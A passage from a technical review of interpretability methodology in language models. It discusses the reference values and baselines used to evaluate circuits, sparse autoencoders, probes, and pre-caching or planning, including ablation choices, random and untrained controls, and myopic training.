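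A researcher who can't decide which reference to use can report results for several. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. It uses the differences between the results to measure how much the effect depends on the replacement, and doesn't assume that one circuit is correct under every replacement.

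### A benchmark with a fixed reference

*MIB* instead fixes the reference for everyone. It supplies matched prompts for each task and tests every circuit by replacing the parts outside the circuit with their values on a matched prompt. The paper acknowledges that this choice largely defines the task. For example, if the matched prompt contains a random new name, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is not the same as producing the right name.

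The benchmark's score is the recovered fraction from the first section, with the logit difference in place of the loss. Its 0% is the model's logit difference after everything is replaced, whereas the original score for the name-completion circuit counts no preference between the names as 0%. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the circuit has 2.6. The original formula gives 2.6 out of 3, or 87%. If replacing everything makes the model prefer the other name by 3, the benchmark's formula gives the same circuit 5.6 out of 6, or 93%.

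*MIB* computes this score for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarises the curve with two measures. The area under the curve rewards circuits for doing the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full model's score. On name completion in Gemma-2-2B, the best method had an area under the curve of 3.20, so its circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did.

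The benchmark also compares replacements for *finding* circuits. The table shows results for edge attribution patching, a simpler version of EAP-IG. The numbers are distances from the full model's score, so lower is better. Random circuits score between 0.72 and 0.75 on these tasks.

| Task and model | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
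| Name completion, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Counterfactual ablation also beat mean ablation in the other eight combinations of task and model. But *MIB* evaluated all these circuits with counterfactual ablation, and it notes that circuits found using that same method should be expected to do better.

*MIB* provides a fairer test by including a small transformer trained to carry out a known name-completion circuit, and measures how well each method ranks the connections in that circuit above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactual values. These differences are small and come from one model, and the best method overall, at 0.81, used counterfactual values. Still, the large advantage of counterfactual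 ablation disappears when the evaluation no longer uses counterfactual values.

Fixing the reference lets researchers measure whether one method beats another on the same test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. These results don't show whether the winning method would also find better circuits under mean ablation.

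### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used mean ablation to define circuits in models built to be easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the researchers hoped each task would use only a small part of the network.

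The study used 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and 9 connections.

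Gao and colleagues concede that this test is weaker than causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get circuits to work when the excluded nodes took resampled values. They defend the mean by arguing that unusual activations should usually harm a circuit, so mean ablation might make circuits look larger than necessary but would rarely make a bad circuit look good. They also checked that ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

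Gao and colleagues prefer the mean over all the training data to matched prompts, which leave intact whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so a circuit can pass the test without the part that copies the name to where the model needs it. Using the mean removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. They found that matched prompts gave good scores more easily but led to less satisfying circuits.

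*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* challenges the claim that the test rarely gives a circuit too high a score. The post describes a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. One task was to continue sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," with "she" or "he". The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense ones: "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

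The original model had no reason to learn this rule, so the search must have assembled the behaviour from parts that did something else, by choosing which nodes to remove. The defence of mean ablation doesn't cover this case. Unusual activations may usually harm a circuit fixed in advance, but a search that keeps the best of many circuits will select the ones that those activations help.

A related test used sentences with two people, in which the pronoun should match the first. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose the correct pronoun in 81% of sentences, so it wasn't using that shortcut. Many of the circuits did use it and got almost all of these sentences wrong.

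Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a few nodes that contribute a little to the right answer can seem sufficient. When the researcher held the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the scale constant isn't a complete remedy, because it made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another.

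The replication used zero ablation for these tests because it had usually given smaller circuits than mean ablation, though a commenter on the post reported the opposite in their own experiments. The evidence therefore counts directly against searching for circuits with zero ablation, and only by analogy against the circuits that Gao and colleagues found with mean ablation. In hindsight, the post's author thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name.

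## Comparing a mechanism with random components, other tasks and untrained networks

Removing a tenth of a model's components usually harms it, whichever components they are, so a comparison set is needed even when the replacement value is carefully chosen. That set can be random or the circuit for a different task. An untrained network can serve as a further reference. The same circuit can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

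### Circuits for six tasks against random sets

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested circuits for six tasks in five language models. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. The models were from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

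For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to estimate how much each attention head and MLP block affected the answer, and listed the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They set the outputs of the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They then did the same with a matched random control, a set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks drawn from outside the circuit. They call the difference necessity:

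necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

For example, if the full model gets 90% of problems right, and this falls to 81% without the random set and 27% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6. The average over all tasks and models was 0.56, so the circuits mattered much more than random components did.

Necessity was low for logical expressions, but Gemma-2-2B chose the right one of two answers only 51% of the time, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose.

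A random control can't always match the circuit's component types. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and an average of 20 to 24 of them were in the top 10% for each prompt, which leaves too few outside the circuit for a matching random set. A control with fewer MLP blocks than the circuit probably does less harm, which makes the circuit look more necessary than it is.

### Another task's circuit as the control

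A component can matter for addition only because the model needs it for everything. To test for this, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without each of the other tasks' circuits

A gap near zero means that removing the addition circuit harms addition no more than removing, say, the science circuit does. Li and Subramani measured the gap in percentage points, for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks and for circuits made of single neurons. They also repeated the experiments with mean ablation:

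| Circuit made of | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks and circuits of neurons beat random sets by a similar margin, but only the neuron circuits were specific to their tasks. The conclusion about heads and MLP blocks therefore depended on the comparison set, but hardly on whether ablation used zero or mean values. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks and 0.86 for neuron circuits.

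The small gap could come partly from using accuracy as the measure. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero even if removing one of them does more harm by a finer measure, such as the probability of the right answer. This is plausible when the circuits contain most of a model's MLP blocks.

The gap is small mainly because the circuits share most of their components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits found with another method, relevance patching, had an overlap of only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the *same* tasks. The search method thus affected which components ended up in a circuit more than the task did. Relevance patching gave slightly more specific circuits, with a gap of 5.4 points, but their necessity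 was only 0.11.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The shared components look general-purpose, which weakens an argument from earlier research. That research found that circuits for name completion and for naming the colours of objects in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads, and took this as a sign that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common.

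The components that remain after discarding those shared by two circuits are usually not task-specific. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and ablated only the components that belonged to one of them. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own. Addition was the exception, as ablating its unshared components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

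Neuron circuits have a different weakness in that they describe little of what the model does on any one prompt. In the median case, a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks covered 89% of the list for a single prompt, while its neuron circuit covered only 4%. Circuits of SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neuron circuits. On name completion, removing the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick the name vary from prompt to prompt.

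They also point out that the circuits can be accurate without being specific to one task, because training may favour parts that the model can reuse for many tasks. If so, editing one of these MLP blocks to change a single behaviour would probably change others. The results cover models of up to four billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so they may not hold for larger models or longer tasks.

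### When every circuit beats every random set

A random control can be so easy to beat that beating it means little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and it should continue with the sixth. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each model and set of words, which gave 75 circuits. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100.

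However, the random connections didn't have to form a path from input to output. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits kept an average of 2.8% of the model's 80,581 connections. Copying by induction needs a chain of at least three connections: from the input to a previous-token head, from that head to an induction head, and from the induction head to the output. The chance that a random 2.8% of connections includes any particular chain of three is 0.028³, or about 1 in 46,000. Many chains are possible, so the chance that at least one survives is higher, but most random sets will still contain too little of any working path to copy anything.

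Even connections that a search method ranks as important can fail because they don't form a connected path. EAP-IG scores each connection separately, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that its top-scoring connections may not form one. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. A fairer random control would draw complete paths from input to output.

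The random control also could not show whether the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms, which was the study's main question. The circuits for different bands did contain different connections. To test whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections shared by all of a model's circuits. They added the connections that ACDC had found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. Depending on the model, the improvement on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band itself. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy only slightly.

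The connections found only for rare words look important for copying rare words when compared with random connections, but comparison with the other bands shows that they help with copying in general. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many sets of connections that work about equally well, and that small differences in the data affect which one it picks.

A finding of no difference is more convincing if the test can detect a difference that exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in these six models. It can still miss very small effects, and because it treats a connection as the same at every token position, it would not detect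 mechanisms that differ only in the positions where they act.

### How many random draws are enough

A researcher can turn a comparison with random components into a p-value by counting how many of them have at least as large an effect as the component under test:

p = (1 + random draws with at least as large an effect) / (1 + all random draws)

The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random draws. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) looked for induction heads in eight small language models. In each, it zeroed the head with the highest induction score and compared the damage to a copying task with the damage from zeroing each of 24 random heads. In three of the models, no random head did as much damage, so p was 1/25, or 0.04, the smallest value possible with 24 draws. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models.

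This test could not give a p-value below 0.04, so a p-value of 0.04 can't show how strong the evidence is. Both models got that value, although the damage was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for random heads in OPT-125M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M. The number of standard deviations is more informative here, but an estimate of the spread from 24 heads is rough, especially if a few heads matter far more than the rest.

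The limit becomes more serious when a researcher runs several tests. If none of eight independent tests had a real effect, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.04 is 28%. A standard correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, which gives 0.00625, and reaching that takes at least 159 random draws. Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so a test of a single head could not reach that threshold even if it used every other head as a control. Saldaña Ulloa does not apply a correction and treats the cross-model results as descriptive. Groups of heads are easier to test because there are about 481 million ways to choose five heads out of 144. Huang could therefore compare five heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random draws.

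Saldaña Ulloa also compared each induction head with the MLP block in the same layer. In Pythia-70M, zeroing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP block lowered it by 2.16. The head is unusual among heads, but this result rules out the stronger claim that attention matters more than the MLP blocks for copying. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that the induction heads are causally involved. An MLP block in this model has about 16 times as many weights as a head, so the comparison is not matched for size. It helps in judging which part of a layer the model can least do without, but not whether a head does more than expected for its size.

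Another task can also serve as a control for a single head. In Pythia-160M, Saldaña Ulloa measured how much better the model predicts real words than impossible strings of letters. Zeroing the top induction head left this difference almost unchanged, at 101% of its original size, so the head affects copying without affecting everything the model does. This check is weak, though, because most of the difference comes from the tokenizer, which splits impossible strings into more pieces than real words.

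### Formal tests of circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues turned such comparisons into formal tests. Their strictest tests check whether a circuit does the task as well as the full model, whether the model retains any information about the task without the circuit, and whether the circuit needs all its connections. For the last test, they add a random path to the circuit and check whether removing one of the circuit's original connections changes the output more than removing one of the added ones.

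Few circuits in trained models could be expected to pass all of these strict tests, so Shi and colleagues also proposed looser ones that compare a circuit with random circuits. One checks whether keeping the circuit preserves the behaviour better than keeping a random circuit, and another checks whether removing it does more harm than removing a random one. Circuits that a compiler built into a model passed the strict tests, while circuits that researchers found in trained models passed to varying degrees. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

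### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

All these controls come from inside a trained network, so they can show that some components matter more than others, but not that an interpretability method has found something the network *learned*. To test that, researchers can apply the same method to a network with random weights. If the results look just as good, they are not evidence of learned computation.

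Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
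| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Initial | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | New random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the two randomised versions, each random weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained one.

Heap and colleagues used a common automated method to judge whether the SAE features were interpretable. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes the feature. It then uses that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are where the feature is active. The score is the chance that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

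In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored near chance. The randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the difference narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the SAEs reproduced the activations were also often similar for both versions.

The loss that researchers usually report for SAEs can't be compared between trained and random networks. It measures how much of the model's performance remains when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, and a random network has no performance to preserve.

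### What random networks inherit from text

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why features in a random network can look meaningful. The simplest is that the features are already in the text. Most words and topics are rare, so each occurrence of a token can be described by a few active features out of many possible ones. Suppose the features of a token have strengths z, and a matrix D turns these into the input vector x, so that x = Dz. A layer with random weights W outputs

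Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of the same features with the same strengths, but each feature points in a new direction. A random network gives the word "Monday" the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on that word. The noise control removes this regularity, which is why its features are so hard to describe.

A real layer is more than a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random MLP. Its outputs were easier to describe with a few features than its inputs, even when the inputs were featureless Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore create some of this structure as well as pass it on from their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

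In earlier research, SAEs did much better on networks trained to play chess than on random ones. The explanation from text also fits this exception. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as an attack on two pieces at once, don't appear in the raw input as rare, separate items the way words do, so a random network can't inherit them.

Another measure did separate trained from random language models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and 2.1 nats if it is equally active on eight. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there respond to ideas rather than particular words, and stayed lower in random models. But high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, since the noise control also had it and its features meant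 nothing. A feature is better evidence of learned computation if it both responds to many different tokens and has a short description that predicts when it is active.

Heap and colleagues show only that a high average score is not enough to establish that SAEs find learned features in trained models. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find them.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the activation space. The paper uses three baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions are random and fixed. In the second, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity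 of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights are random and fixed. The rest of the SAE is trained as usual in each baseline.

They trained these SAEs mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with fully trained ones on four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
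| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. But the baselines that score this well are not very random. The 0.79 for explained variance comes from the soft-frozen SAE. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal while meeting its constraint.

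The fully frozen baselines are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. In the editing test, they scored around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions more than 70% accurate. The exception was concept detection, where the researchers picked the single feature that best separated, for instance, positive from negative reviews. In one setting, the SAE with random directions and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features, at least one is likely to match a concept by chance.

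Explained variance and editing thus distinguish trained SAEs from those with frozen parts, but they don't establish that the trained features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features in this data occurred independently of one another, which isn't true of real text, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

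### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises these checks. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, and report its uncertainty and the alternatives they tested it against. The paper compares a result with chance by applying the same method to many randomised networks and computing a p-value, as for random heads. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

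The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that the network represents the property. The results depended heavily on the reference:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All layers better | No layer distinguishable |
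| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, with large effects | Only middle layers better |
| Location of places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings better | Final layers better |

BERT, an older language model, may still have learned something about sentiment despite the first result. The probe used the average activation over a whole review, and words such as "awful" remain recognisable after passing through random layers. A randomised network is therefore a hard baseline to beat when a property depends mostly on which words occur. The trained model's advantage also grew in later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it.

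The choice of which weights to randomise affects what counts as learned about the location of places. A probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in their coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers add. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the geographical information stored in them would have counted as a product of training.

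Other claims need different comparisons. Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters to the result, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have fitted arbitrary labels. A partly trained network can show whether a mechanism appeared late in training. Several of these checks need no retraining and little computing time, so limited compute is a poor reason to leave them out.

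The paper itself calls passing such a test a low bar. Testing a method on a randomised network can reveal that it finds structure everywhere, but it can't help a researcher choose between explanations that all fit the trained network. The paper's example is an OR gate whose two inputs, components A and B, both copy the network's input, which is 0 or 1. If components left out of a circuit are set to zero, a circuit of A alone, B alone or both always gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit still doesn't single out one explanation, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

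A further intervention distinguishes the circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when the researcher changes B. Only the circuit with both components matches the full network every time. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and the 75 copying circuits suggest that there can be many candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until someone finds such an intervention. For the small network, this means reporting that either component is enough, without naming one of them as the mechanism.

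## Comparing a model with one built so that it cannot use the mechanism

A researcher can compare a trained network with a restricted-architecture baseline, a second model whose design rules out the mechanism. Unlike a network ablated after training, the baseline has learned whatever substitutes its design allows, so the difference in loss between the original network and the baseline measures what the mechanism adds to the best available alternative.

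### Attention-only transformers with zero, one and two layers

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without MLP blocks. These models are simple enough to show what each extra layer makes possible. With no layers, such a model can learn only bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow a given token.

At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions to set its attention weights, and uses those weights to sum the values. In a one-layer model, a head can learn rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely", such as making "mind" more likely after "in" when "keep" came earlier.

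Even these rules are limited, because how strongly a head attends from "in" to "keep" doesn't depend on the word it favours, and the words it favours after attending to "keep" don't depend on "in". A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, which is called composition. Induction heads need composition because they rely on information from previous-token heads. They work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

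A one-layer model is an imperfect baseline for induction because it can also copy. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy earlier tokens to places where they were plausible. Comparing a one-layer model with a two-layer model therefore shows only what induction adds to this cruder copying. The two-layer model also has more heads. Without composition, it is equivalent to a one-layer model with extra heads, so a fairer baseline would be a one-layer model with the same total number of heads.

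Elhage and colleagues also used ablation to remove one kind of composition from a trained two-layer model. They recorded its attention patterns, ran it again with those patterns fixed, and blocked information that passed through two heads in turn. This barely changed the loss. But fixing the patterns preserved the composition that induction needs, in which one head's output determines where another head attends. The ablation could isolate one use of the second layer, while a one-layer baseline removes all of them.

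### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine's *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) uses restricted models to study whether language models prepare information for later tokens. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer's internal state at one position often contains information about tokens further ahead. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes features that will help later even if they are irrelevant to the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help predict the next token also turn out to be useful later.

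Ordinary training rewards pre-caching. It adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if the weights changed slightly. The prediction at position 20 uses keys and values from position 5, so the loss at position 20 also affects what the model learns to compute at position 5. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this double role, in which each internal state contributes to the next prediction and supplies information to every later position.

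*Myopic training* prevents the gradient of later losses from reaching earlier positions. The model has the same architecture and can still read earlier positions, but the loss at position 20 affects only what it learns to compute at position 20. Training therefore does not reward pre-caching, though the model can still use breadcrumbs.

Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens:

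| Model | Restriction | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | None | 3.28 |
| Myopic | No gradient from later losses to earlier positions | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Reads the vanilla model's earlier states, and learns only to predict the next token | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | Cannot read earlier tokens | 5.33 |

These losses support three different claims about looking beyond the current token:

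| Comparison | Difference (nats) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram and vanilla | 2.05 | The value of reading earlier tokens |
| Myopic and vanilla | 0.12 | The value of pre-caching |
| Vanilla and locally myopic | 0.02 | What the vanilla model gives up now to help later |

Wu and colleagues call the difference of 0.12 the myopia gap. It is about 6% of the total value of reading earlier tokens, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that value in a model of this size. Like a recovered fraction, this percentage depends on the null model. If the null model were uniform guessing, which has a loss of 10.8, pre-caching would account for only 1.6% of the improvement. The bigram model is the better reference here because its predictions already use everything the current token alone reveals about the next one.

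The difference of 0.02 bears on the narrower question of how much accuracy on the next token the vanilla model gives up. The locally myopic model is a second network that gets its information about the past from the trained vanilla model, so it can devote all its own computation to the next token. It gains very little from this, which suggests that the vanilla model gives up little. But Wu and colleagues report only one loss for each model, and a difference this small could partly reflect variation between training runs.

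### Tasks that require preparation

To check that myopic training can reveal pre-caching, Wu and colleagues built a task that rewards it. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence of random numbers. At most positions it only has to return the current number x, but at some it has to return a sum over the previous ten:

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀)

The easiest solution is to compute the sine of each number as it arrives and add up the stored sines when needed. But a number's own sine is useless for the answer at its own position, so myopic training never rewards computing it there. The table shows the error, scaled so that a model that always answers zero scores 1.26:

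| Share of positions that need the sum | Vanilla | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The vanilla model learned to store the sines even when only 1% of positions needed the sum, which gave each sine about a 90% chance of never being used. Wu and colleagues confirmed with probes that the sine was present after the first layer.

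The myopic model could in principle read the ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once in its last layer. That requires one small MLP block to approximate a function of ten variables, which is much harder. A larger model might manage it, so even this large gap depends on model size as well as the task.

Multiplication gave a similar result. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, a vanilla model was right 99% of the time and a myopic one 26%. Padding the numbers with zeros helped the vanilla model, presumably because it used the extra positions for intermediate calculations. For two five-digit numbers, the same padding reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%.

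*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's earlier computation shares with its later states. It too reports that models look further ahead when their training task requires it, so the myopia gap on ordinary text is not a fixed property of transformers.

### What a small gap can hide

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models further on ordinary text, with and without the myopic restriction. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest they tested. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small models but becomes significant in larger ones.

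They also warn that a small gap shows only that *some* model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, not that a given model doesn't use it. Myopic training can help as well as hurt, because a model that ignores later tokens can devote more of its capacity to the next one. Suppose this improves its present predictions by 0.50 nats, while the lack of preparation worsens its later predictions by 0.62 nats. The gap is 0.12 nats, the same as if the gain were 0.01 and the loss 0.13, but in the first case the vanilla model devotes far more of its capacity to the future.

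The locally myopic model helps to tell these cases apart. If preparing for later tokens made the vanilla model much worse at predicting the next one, the locally myopic model should have a large advantage. Its advantage was only 0.02 nats. But this test detects pre-caching only when it makes the next prediction worse, and a model with spare capacity can prepare for later tokens without that loss.

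Myopic training leaves another way for apparently useless features to appear. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position will also appear at others, where it may not help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) prevents this by training one model on the first part of each text and another on the rest. The second model can still use the first one's keys and values. With myopic training added, the first model's weights no longer depend on the later text. The ordinary myopia gap therefore doesn't measure everything a model computes that later turns out to be useful.

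### Evidence of planning in rhyming verse

Later studies have found what looks like much stronger evidence that models think ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the researchers found features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these features, the model more often ended the second line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and also changed the words leading up to it.

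The reference here was the same trained model with some features altered, so the experiment tests whether this model uses a representation of the coming rhyme on particular prompts. The myopia gap measures how much average loss rises when training doesn't reward preparation. The two results are compatible, because a mechanism that lowered the loss by 2 nats on one token in every thousand would lower the average by only 0.002, yet it could determine how nearly every couplet ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far more capable than GPT-2 small, and Wu and colleagues found that the gap grows with model size.

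Planning also differs from pre-caching. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a representation of a future word as planning only if it both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In their example, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and a feature for "accountant" leads the model to write "an" rather than "a". That feature helps with the next token, so it could be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' terms, and a myopic model could learn it too. Conversely, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". If this affects only the later word "Austin", and not the "is" in between, it may be pre-caching but isn't planning.

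The choice of reference also affects which models appear to plan. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in couplets written by Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They altered features so that the model aimed for a new rhyme, let it write a line, and then removed the last word. The resulting line did not lead to the new rhyme more reliably than the model's original line did.

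Maar and colleagues tested 23 models, including Qwen-3 models, and found evidence of planning in all of them, even those with one billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which they estimated by how often lines written for one rhyme ended up with another. This shows that the words of a line contain some hint of its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison was more demanding, because the altered line had to lead to the new rhyme better than a line written for a different rhyme did.

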